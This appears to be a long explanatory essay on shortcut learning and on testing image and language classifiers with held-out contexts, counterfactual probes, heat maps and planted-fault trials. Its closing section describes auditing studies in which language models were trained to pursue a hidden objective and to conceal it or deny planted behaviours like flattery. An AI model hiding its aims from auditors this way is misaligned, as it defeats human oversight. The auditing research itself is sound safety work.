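The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target recogniser that the US Air Force tried with two sensors. The Air Force first gave it data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then switched to a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, said that after the switch the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it was 90 per cent confident in its answers.

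The 90 per cent is the program's reported confidence in its answers, not a test score as the article's headline suggests. A recogniser of this kind usually attaches a number to each answer, meant to be the probability that the answer is right. Simpson was comparing that number with how often the program was right. The article gives no score for the original conditions, saying only that the program had performed well.

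The only evidence is one general's remarks, which don't give the number of images or describe the program. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody outside the project can tell which change mattered, or whether the program had relied on a shortcut. Simpson himself blamed the training data.

Zech and colleagues compared the pneumonia risks that their networks predicted with the actual rates of pneumonia. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rose equally fast. For the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, the slope was 0.047, so the predicted risk rose about twenty times as fast as the real one. A buyer therefore can't rely on a system's predicted risks to show when conditions are unfamiliar.

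### Evidence that good scores carry over

Despite these cases, a large body of evidence suggests that a same-source score is still informative elsewhere. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped noticeably, but the systems' ranking stayed almost exactly the same.

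In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended this to more than 3,000 trained models and many other changes of context. They plotted each model's accuracy on the same-source test against its accuracy in the new context, on a scale that stretches out values near 0 and 100 per cent. The points mostly fell along a straight line. In the table, an R² of 1 would mean that the same-source score predicts the new-context score perfectly.

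| Change of context | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| New wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| New wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

A simple mathematical model gives one reason for such a line. Suppose that the new context weakens the useful signal by a factor α, multiplies the noise by γ, and also shifts the data in a random direction. With many features, a random shift is unlikely to matter much to any particular system, and for simple linear classifiers

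Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the stretching function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a system with 95 per cent accuracy falls to about 87.5 per cent and one with 99 per cent falls to about 95 per cent, so their ranking stays the same.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with special methods that researchers had invented to help systems cope with new contexts. On seven datasets, carefully done ordinary training did as well as the best of these methods. This result is awkward for anyone who thinks shortcuts are a major problem.

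Branwen, who traced the tank story, accepts in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that biased datasets are a real problem but thinks people exaggerate it. Developers now routinely vary the brightness, colours and cropping of training images, which makes crude cues less useful. They usually start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs. Heatmaps can show when a system relies on the wrong part of an image. Branwen also cites a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a car recogniser's score fell from 57 to 36 per cent on another collection of photographs, and notes that none of the recognisers they tested dropped to near zero. Branwen argues that if the problem were common and serious, people could name many deployed systems that it had made useless.

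Branwen claims only that the technical precautions make a brightness detector unlikely, and they do. But they do not prevent large losses of accuracy in new contexts. Beery and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet and varied the colours and cropping, and their error rate still doubled. Zech and DeGrave also started from ImageNet networks. The lack of known disasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because few buyers investigate why a system performs poorly. For example, hospital software that warns of sepsis has performed poorly in use, but that alone does not show whether it relied on a shortcut. Still, Branwen is right that a loss of accuracy is much more common in these studies than a total collapse.

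### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) explain the straight lines differently. A new context reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there, and in many popular benchmarks it may keep working.

Suppose one vehicle detector relies on shape and is right 90 per cent of the time everywhere. Another relies on darkness, which matches the right answer in 95 per cent of the original photographs and 92 per cent of photographs from a new wood. The darkness detector scores higher on both tests, so its lead on the original photographs correctly predicts its lead in the new wood, even though it responds to darkness, not vehicles. The shape detector scores higher only where darkness matches the right answer less than 90 per cent of the time.

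Salaudeen and colleagues worked out when a change of context exposes reliance on a shortcut, and proved that the strong positive relation between scores in the old and new contexts should then disappear. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still showed this relation. If shortcuts still work on these benchmarks, that would also explain why ordinary training did so well for Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, since a method that discards shortcuts would have no advantage.

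The mathematical model behind the straight line assumes that the random shift is unrelated to what the systems learned. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the straight-line relationship can fail if somebody chooses the shift to hurt the systems under test. A shortcut that reverses in a new hospital would have a similar effect.

They also found an exception in a test on breast-cancer tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the same-source test scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than chance, to 95 per cent on this tissue. A buyer comparing those models by their same-source scores would have learned almost nothing about how they would perform at the new hospital.

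Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can make the models with better same-source scores do worse elsewhere. Medical data often has both. For instance, software that read radiologists' reports supplied the labels for both of Zech's large collections.

An average can also hide a failure within a benchmark. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the new-context images of widely used benchmarks for groups on which models with higher same-source accuracy did not tend to be more accurate. They found such groups, some of them large, even where the overall correlation was strongly positive. A search through enough images will turn up some of these groups by chance, but the images in each group had recognisable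 content in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Miller and colleagues' results are good evidence about the changes they tested. A buyer who wants to classify satellite images from later years can reasonably prefer the system with the better same-source score, but can't reasonably expect it to keep that score. The results do not establish that the systems avoid shortcuts, because a system that uses a shortcut can stay on the line relating same-source scores to scores on new data as long as the shortcut keeps working.

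Salaudeen and colleagues establish that a benchmark with a strong straight line is a poor test for shortcuts. A benchmark without a line may also be a poor test, because scores can scatter when the test contains many near-duplicates and so has fewer independent images than it seems. Miller and colleagues reproduced this effect in a simulation. Neither group has measured how often shortcuts stop working in the places where buyers use their systems.

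### A new place with the same cue

Testing in a held-out context does not expose a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, just as well in new hospitals. If more men than women test positive in both places, a network can use sex to raise its score in both. Patients' positioning also differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets. Shortcuts may therefore account for some of the 0.70 or 0.76 that the networks scored in new hospitals.

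Adding more contexts does not necessarily help. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports experiments with coloured handwritten digits. Colour usually indicated the right answer in two contexts and the wrong one in a third. Standard training methods did well in the first two and badly in the third. Adding a context where colour indicated the right answer left the worst score far below the typical one, but adding one where colour was misleading closed most of the gap, presumably because the systems could then learn not to rely on it.

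A tester should choose contexts where a cue the system may rely on is missing or reversed, even if testing at the next available hospital would be more convenient. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for events that break old patterns, such as a pandemic.

Zech and colleagues warn that a network trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays may instead learn to detect the chest tube used to treat them, which is much easier to see. Hospitals everywhere use these tubes, so the network could pass tests at one hospital after another and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Testing it on X-rays taken before treatment would reveal the fault, even if they all came from the hospital that supplied the training data.

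## Tests that change one detail at a time

A tester who suspects that a network detects chest tubes can also check this without X-rays from before treatment. The tester takes an X-ray of a patient with a tube and a still-collapsed lung, erases the tube with image-editing software, and gives the network both versions. The lung is unchanged, so the answer should be too. If it switches to "no collapse", the network was relying on the tube, at least for this patient.

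The two X-rays form a counterfactual probe, a pair of test items that differ in one chosen detail. Here the detail is irrelevant to the right answer. A tester can also change a detail that decides the right answer, and then the system's answer should change too. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives an example from the reading task in which a system judges whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". Both of the longer sentences contain every word of the shorter one, so a system that only checks for those words will answer "follows" both times.

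Testers need both edits that should change the answer and edits that should not. A system that always answers "collapsed" would pass every probe that erases a tube, and a system that changes its answer after any edit could pass many probes where the answer should change.

### Scoring pairs instead of items

Suppose a tester has 100 pairs like the one about the judge and the actor. The word-matching system gets the first item of each pair right and the second wrong, so it scores 100 out of 200 on items, about what random guessing would score. If the tester counts a pair only when both answers are right, the system scores 0 out of 100, while random guessing would score about 25. A pair score far below 25 per cent therefore suggests that the system follows a rule that ignores the decisive detail.

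If a system is right on a share a of the original items and a share b of the edited ones, its pair score must lie within these limits:

a + b − 1 ≤ share of pairs right ≤ the smaller of a and b

A system that gets 90 per cent of the originals and 80 per cent of the edited items right could get both items right in anywhere from 70 to 80 per cent of the pairs.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a small vision-language model, which answers questions about images, counted things such as an animal's legs in 197 pairs of images. One image in each pair showed the usual number, and the other had been edited to show a different number. The model was right on 138 of the normal images and 6 of the edited ones. It therefore got 37 per cent of the images right, but got both images right in at most 3 per cent of the pairs. For 131 of the 138 normal images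 it got right, it gave the same number for the edited version.

### Four experiments from 2019 and 2020

McCoy and colleagues looked for three versions of the word-matching rule. They generated 30,000 items from sentence templates they had written, and the rule gives the right answer for half of them. BERT, which they had trained on the MultiNLI sentence pairs, scored 84 per cent on the ordinary MultiNLI test. The table gives its percentage of correct answers on the new items, where guessing would get 50.

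| Rule: the second sentence follows if its words… | Rule is right | Rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| all occur in the first sentence | 95 | 16 |
| occur there in an unbroken run | 99 | 4 |
| form a complete phrase or clause there | 98 | 16 |

BERT scored zero on sentence pairs that differed only by swapping subject and object, such as "The senator mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senator." Its training data, MultiNLI, contained few counterexamples to the first rule, that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Where the rule applied, 2,158 training examples agreed with it and 261 did not, so it was right 89 per cent of the time. People also found the new sentences harder, but unlike BERT, crowd workers did about equally well whether the second sentence followed (75 per cent right) or didn't (77 per cent). Three linguists averaged 97 per cent overall.

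Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, examined BERT's performance on a task in which a system gets a claim and a reason and chooses which of two further statements connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run out of 20 scored 77 per cent, close to the average of 80 per cent for untrained people.

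The word "not" was a clue to some of the answers. It appeared in only one of the two statements in 64 per cent of the items, and choosing that statement was right in 61 per cent of those cases. In a partial-input control, BERT scored 71 per cent from the two statements alone, without the claim or the reason. Niven and Kao then gave every item a twin with the claim negated, which swapped the right and wrong choices. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the correct connecting statement is that all other search engines redirect to it. A system that reads only the two statements makes the same choice for both twins and gets exactly one right, so if it scored 77 per cent on the originals, it would score 23 per cent on the negated versions. On the balanced test, BERT's best score was 53 per cent and its average was 50.

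Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems fair for the versions they tested. But they had only 1,210 training examples, so the result is weaker evidence about what BERT might have learned from a larger or better-balanced set.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned the method into a routine procedure. Researchers, in most cases the people who had built the original dataset, took items from ten language tests and made small edits that usually changed the right answer. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. The researchers did not look at any model's answers while editing, because their edits would then have targeted that model's quirks. The last column of the table counts a set only if the system answered every item in it correctly.

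| Task | Original test (%) | Edited items (%) | Whole sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The sets in the middle row contain about three items on average and the others contain two, so the last column cannot be used to rank the rows. The most striking result is in the bottom row, where the system had to decide which earlier word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded", but in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". A system choosing at random would get both sentences right in about a quarter of the pairs, and this one did so in fewer. It apparently had a fixed preference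 for each combination of words, whatever came next. The same type of system had scored 95.7 per cent on a standard test of grammatical analysis.

Edited items could be harder than the originals, so Gardner and colleagues answered some themselves, and nobody answered items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on four of the datasets. The systems' scores fell much more on three of those four.

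In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. A dog might be placed on the background of another dog picture or of a picture from a randomly chosen class. The object is the same in both cases, so the difference between the two scores measures how much the class of the background matters. The table compares two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on the nine classes.

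| Trained on | Unedited (%) | New background, same class (%) | New background, random class (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| Nine classes only | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |

A buyer could not tell the two networks apart on unedited images, but the second depended on the background more than twice as much as the first. Xiao and colleagues found that neither the number of classes nor the amount of training data explained the difference.

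They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. Because that figure reflects the worst of many backgrounds, a buyer can learn from it what an adversary could provoke, but very little about the error rate in ordinary use.

### The same probes on newer systems

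Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, repeated the background experiment on 35 image models, with 1,000 possible classes instead of nine. They pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to completely unrelated. Every model's accuracy fell as the background became less related, by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least related backgrounds. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, showed the same trend. On backgrounds with no object, six representative models predicted the missing object's class 13 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

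For a minority of backgrounds, more often streets, rooms and other human surroundings, recognition instead improved the less related the background was to the object. The result also depends on the definition of "related". Bersch and colleagues measured it by how image classifiers arrange their classes, and the curves looked different when they switched to a dictionary-like hierarchy of words.

Vision-language models have had more trouble with edits to familiar things. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a stripe to the Adidas logo, a leg to a dog, or a row to a chessboard, and asked five leading models of the time to count. The models got everything right on a sample of unedited images but averaged 17 per cent accuracy when counting in the edited ones. They scored 1 per cent on birds with three legs. About three-quarters of all answers on edited images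 gave the number that would have been correct before the edit. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when the researchers blanked out the background, so the surroundings seem to have made the models more likely to answer from memory.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) found smaller but still large drops. GPT-5 fell from 78.3 per cent on original images to 46.7 on edited ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 70.7 to 46.6. Both models have since been superseded. The questions reminded the models of what is normally true before asking about the image, which made the test harsher than Vo's, which used neutral questions.

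A failed probe does not matter for every use. A model that expects the usual number of parts does little harm when captioning holiday photographs, but one used for inspection has to notice when a part is missing.

A failed probe does not prove that the system lacks the ability, either. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put 16 worked examples in the prompt, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5". The largest model they tested gained 27 points on edited images and 3 on unedited ones without any retraining, so it could evidently already see the legs. A buyer can count that ability only if the system will run with the same examples in its prompt. The examples may also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, since a smaller version of the model gained 33 points at counting in edited images but lost 7 in ordinary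 ones.

### Faults in the edits

An edit can change more than the tester intended. Cutting out an object leaves rough edges and perhaps a rim of its old surroundings, which may cause a system to make errors. Xiao and colleagues therefore included backgrounds of the same class, which involve the same cutting and pasting. The network trained on all of ImageNet lost 19.9 points between the unedited images and the random backgrounds, but it lost 13.9 points even when the background was of the same class. Without this control, a tester would have attributed all 19.9 points to the background's class, more than three times its effect of 6 points.

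Software that fills the hole left by a removed object introduces its own biases. Xiao and colleagues avoided it because a program trained on many images of flowers might fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues used it, under human supervision, to make their empty backgrounds. They also checked separately that the object's size, position and edge sharpness did not explain the fall in accuracy.

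Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, found a neat control for erased objects. They erased, say, a keyboard from a desk and asked a model whether the picture contained a keyboard. Then they asked about some unrelated object that was also absent from the same edited picture. The model's reliance on the surroundings is

reliance = error rate on the erased object − error rate on the unrelated object

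If a model wrongly reports the erased keyboard 40 per cent of the time and an absent giraffe 10 per cent of the time, its reliance is the difference, 0.30. Any general confusion from the editing should affect both questions, so the subtraction should remove it. Placebo edits, tested on two models, moved the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

The other danger is that an edit accidentally changes the right answer, or fails to change it when it should. McCoy and colleagues point out that if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, so the swapped sentence is uncertain rather than false. They therefore asked only whether the second sentence follows from the first. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) notes that even minor changes to a text can drastically alter its meaning.

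People can catch most such mistakes, but it takes time. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes for most edits, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand, and about 15 minutes each for grammatical analysis. Generating images is much faster. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes a pipeline that makes a single local change meant to make one wrong answer unambiguously right. It succeeded in 4,396 of 5,079 attempts, taking 17 hours and costing about 640 yuan. However, a person might not accept a successful edit as a fair test item, so others add a review. For *CounterCount* (2026), reviewers either passed each pair of images or sent it back. Wang and colleagues had two people label every image of a familiar object without knowing the intended answer, and kept an image only if both chose that answer. Vo and colleagues started with a list of 100 animals and ended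 with usable pictures of 91.

These reviews make it likely that the official answer is right, but they can't rule out traces too faint for a person to notice. A generated test therefore still needs a control, such as the unrelated object.

### Cues that nobody suspected

A tester will think to erase a chest tube from an X-ray only if they suspect that the model relies on it. Changing the detail that determines the correct answer requires less guesswork, because everything else in the item stays the same. Niven and Kao's twinned items cancelled every cue in the two statements, including any they had not noticed. Erasing the vehicle from a woodland photograph would similarly expose a detector that relied on darkness or camera distance. But it would miss a detector that had learned to recognise one particular truck, because erasing the vehicle also removes that cue.

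Passing tests for ten cues is little evidence that a model will pass a test for an eleventh. Mohammad and Younis measured how much 18 models relied on the surroundings in a picture and how much they relied on misleading text pasted into it. The correlation between the two was −0.34, with an uncertainty range of −0.76 to 0.20, so a model that resisted one cue was not noticeably more likely to resist the other. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can reveal a fault but can't confirm that there is none.

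Training against a known cue has the same weakness. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items from their templates to the training data, BERT got almost all the test items right. When they left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT still coped with several of them, but it got every passive item wrong where the second sentence does follow, like the one about the judge and the actor. It had seen only passives where the answer was "doesn't follow", and had probably learned a new rule that passives always get that answer. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports something similar for images. Training on drawings of animals with odd numbers of legs raised two small models' scores on Vo's edited animals from zero to between 22 and 35 per cent, but gains on the other subjects were smaller and less consistent.

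A test in a held-out context is better than a probe at revealing cues that nobody had listed, because many things change at once, but for the same reason a lower score doesn't identify the cause. DeGrave's group therefore used both methods on the COVID-19 networks. If a cue holds in every hospital, as the chest tube does, and nobody has kept X-rays from before treatment, a probe may be the only practical test.

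A probe also leaves open how often the cue will mislead the system in use. Mohammad and Younis combine the two pieces of information. For a single cue, their estimate is

predicted error = ordinary error + reliance × share of cases where the cue misleads

Suppose one model has an ordinary error of 10 per cent and a reliance of 0.40, and another has 15 per cent and 0.10. The first is better only when the cue misleads in fewer than one case in six. They fixed their predictions in advance, then tested the method on new photographs in which most questions were misleading. On two collections, choosing by this estimate instead of by ordinary error cut the chosen model's error from 30.4 to 18.8 per cent. On a third, COCO, they had predicted an improvement but found none.

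## Looking inside the system, and trials with planted faults

Most of the tests described so far work better when somebody already suspects a cue. Investigators can find cues to test by looking inside the system, as happened when a saliency map marked the bubbles around Thomas Dietterich's insects. But a map can miss a shortcut, or point to one that the system does not use. Researchers study how often this happens by planting faults and then trying to detect them.

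### How a heat map divides up a decision

A relevance map takes the score that a system gave to one answer for one image and divides it among the pixels. Investigators usually draw it as a heat map, with the largest shares in the brightest colours. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score and works back through the system one layer at a time. Each unit passes its credit back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

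R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

Here R_j is the credit of unit j and z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j. No credit is lost, so the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

Suppose a horse detector gives a picture a score of 8, of which 2 comes from unit A and 6 from unit B. Unit A received 3 from the part of the picture with the horse and 1 from the grass, so its 2 points split into 1.5 for the horse and 0.5 for the grass. Unit B received 4 from a caption in the corner and 1 from the grass, so its 6 points split into 4.8 for the caption and 1.2 for the grass. The caption ends up with 4.8 of the 8 points and the horse with only 1.5. Real networks also have negative contributions, and a map depends partly on which of several rules investigators choose for handling them.

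Many other maps use the gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. For example, when a network had learned to play the video game Breakout, the relevance map highlighted the ball, while the gradient map highlighted the area around it, because moving the ball there would have changed the network's score most.

### The photographer's tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two systems on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. The other was a neural network. Overall the network was clearly better, but on horses the two scored almost the same, 80.5 and 81.6 per cent. (The measure is average precision, which rewards a system for ranking the pictures with horses above the others.)

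In the relevance maps for horses, most of the network's relevance fell on the horse and rider, but the older classifier's often fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labelled it a horse. These counterfactual probes are stronger evidence than the map that led the researchers to try them.

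Four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the tag cannot account for the classifier's whole score. To find its other strategies, the researchers computed a map for every horse photograph, shrank the maps to the same size and used a clustering program to group similar ones. A person then only has to look at a few groups instead of hundreds of maps. The program also indicates how clearly the groups separate. The maps fell into four groups: the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. Hurdles might still help the classifier recognize horses at another horse show, but not in a field.

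The same method exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the developers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. Around aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. Changing the type of padding strongly affected its answers. People had already looked through individual maps for all 20 kinds of object and missed the shortcut.

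### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Developers often build many classifiers on one foundation model trained on images without labels for the final task. A shortcut in the foundation model can then spread to all of them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). This type of foundation model outputs a list of numbers for each image rather than a classification, and images it treats as similar get similar lists. The researchers therefore extended relevance propagation to divide the similarity of two images among pairs of regions, one from each image.

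PubMedCLIP, a medical model, treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because of writing on the images. CLIP, a general model, matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. CLIP and two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, matched photographs of fish by the people in them and largely ignored the fish.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers on top of these models and tested them on images where the shortcut no longer helped. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the classes.

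| Model and task | Original test | Changed test | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP, COVID-19 | 88.6 | 75.2 | Only images from the collection that supplied the COVID-19 cases |
| CLIP, trucks | 85.0 | 80.5 | A logo on every image |
| SimCLR, fish | 82.2 | 78.6 | Only images with people |
| Barlow Twins, fish | 83.1 | 75.6 | Only images with people |
| Network trained with labels, fish | 86.2 | 84.2 | Only images with people |

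In the COVID-19 test, the false alarm rate rose from 14 to 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 25 COVID-free images, but a rate anywhere near it would rule out clinical use.

Kauffmann and colleagues blame how the models learn more than the data they learn from. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, and text that appears in a picture is very useful for that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is often enough to match them. Collecting more photographs of the same kind may therefore not help.

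They found another shortcut in a factory inspection system that flags a product if its photograph differs too much from photographs of sound products. The system's F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, was 0.92 out of 1. Maps that separated coarse from fine detail showed that each decision was based partly on fine-grained noise in the background. The researchers then shrank the photographs with better software, which smooths away such noise. The pictures improved, but the system missed 26 per cent of defects, up from 4 per cent.

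Slightly blurring the system's input images raised its score under the new conditions from 0.80 to 0.93. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to writing raised its accuracy on trucks with logos to 85.0 per cent. Both repairs worked, which is good evidence that the causes identified from the maps were the right ones.

### Why the detection method needs a test of its own

Papers like these report the shortcuts that maps revealed, but nobody can list the ones they missed. If a map of an ordinary system shows nothing suspicious, the system may be sound or the method may have failed. Planting a fault resolves this, because the investigators then know the right answer. They also need sound systems for comparison, since a method that flags every system would catch every fault.

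Suppose researchers build 50 vehicle detectors with a planted shortcut and 50 sound ones, and a method flags 40 of the faulty detectors and 20 of the sound ones. Its severity against that shortcut is 0.8 and its false alarm rate is 0.4. A buyer who gave a detector a 0.6 probability of recognising vehicles should then revise it as follows:

P(vehicle | no alarm) = (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

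P(vehicle | alarm) = (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43

Without both rates, the buyer cannot work out either number. The calculation also assumes that the method works as well on the real detector's faults as on the planted ones.

### The husky and the wolf

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a faulty classifier they built to tell huskies from wolves, to test whether people would notice the fault. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and they write: "We trained this bad classifier intentionally." This is the best-known planted fault in machine learning, but it is usually retold as an accident in which researchers are surprised to find that their network has learned to detect snow. Lapuschkin and colleagues cite it as another example of what they had found in the horse photographs.

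The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They first saw ten predictions. The two wrong ones were for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with an explanation that marked the regions behind each prediction.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

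The explanations probably helped, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without them. The fault was also easy to find. Snow is plain to see, both errors pointed to it, and nearly half the students had mentioned it before seeing any explanation.

The same paper describes a shortcut that arose naturally. A classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism relied partly on authors' names and message headers. It scored 94.0 per cent on test posts from the same source, while a version trained after the researchers had removed many of these clues scored 88.6. On websites about the two subjects, the original scored 57.3 per cent and the cleaned version 69.0, so a buyer going by the test score would have chosen the worse classifier. Most of the online workers who saw explanations from both classifiers side by side picked the cleaned version.

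### A shortcut nobody has been told to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues set a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they marked the images of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the mark, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network faulty if it then reassigned more than 85 per cent of these images to the marked class, and sound if it reassigned fewer than 10 per cent whichever mark they added.

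They then compared heat maps from four gradient-based methods, on a similarity scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. For hand X-rays with a tag, the maps of faulty networks scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. An investigator who already suspected the tag could therefore see it highlighted, but the maps of sound networks also highlighted it, scoring 0.46 to 0.61. With the dog photographs, one method gave a higher score for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

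An investigator who does not know about the tag may have only images without it. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods produced maps whose similarity between faulty and sound networks was 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut, although by their own rule of thumb these figures mean the maps looked quite different. However, a buyer has no sound network for comparison and would probably not know how to interpret the difference.

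They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The table gives the median answer, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). "Warned" means the researchers had told participants about possible shortcuts.

| Explanation | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned | Sound, not warned | Sound, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
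| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made participants who had not been warned slightly more doubtful about the faulty classifier, but not enough to reject it. Only participants who had been warned and saw scores for named concepts rejected it, and that method works only if somebody thinks to name the right concept.

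*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all. Adebayo and colleagues also did not test relevance propagation or grouping many maps, which had found the aeroplane padding when nobody suspected it. Their results are a good reason not to rely on someone looking at a few heat maps, but they do not rule out every explanation method.

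### Auditing trials on language models

In a language model, the planted fault can be a hidden aim. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that rates answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Their methods included a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can label. They also included having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because that message might reveal what the model had learned to conceal.

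A trial with one model cannot establish which tools work in general, and human teams cannot repeat it once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests, in four models. They taught the behaviour through either sample conversations or invented documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

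With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tools raised the success rate to between 52 and 58 per cent by using a second model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the model being tested. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment. On those models, the average rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger concealment, these tools lowered the agent's success rate by nearly 4 points.

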